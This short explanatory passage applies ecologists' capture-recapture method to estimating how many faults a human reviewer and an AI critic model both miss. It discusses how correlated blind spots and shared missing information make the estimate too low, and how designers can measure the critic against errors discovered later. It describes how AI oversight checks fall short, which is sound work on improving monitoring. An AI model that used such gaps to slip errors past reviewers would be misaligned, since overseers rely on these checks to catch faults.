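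Ecologists estimate the size of a population by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many turn up in the next catch. The same method can estimate how many faults a reviewer and an AI critic have both missed, if the reviewer searches before she sees the critic's list. If she finds 10 faults, the critic finds 16, and eight are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 16 ÷ 8 = 20. Together they have found 18, so about two remain. This assumes that the two searches are independent. If both tend to notice the same obvious faults, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. The true total could be 40, but the work would look nearly clean because the reviewer and critic agreed so often.

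A critic model from another company may have different blind spots, but even two quite different models can miss the same thing if they lack the same information. If one AI diagnoses a chest infection from the GP's notes and another criticizes the diagnosis using the same notes, neither has any evidence of the sore calf. The critic could list "legs not examined" as a possible fault, but somebody would then have to examine the patient's legs.

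The designer can reduce the number of errors that both AIs miss by giving the critic information the first AI didn't have, such as the results of running the code or a test result that came back later. To measure how many they still miss, the designer needs errors that were discovered another way, for instance when a patient returned with a clot or a program failed in use. The designer can then run the critic on the original work, without telling it what happened later, and count how many of those errors it lists.
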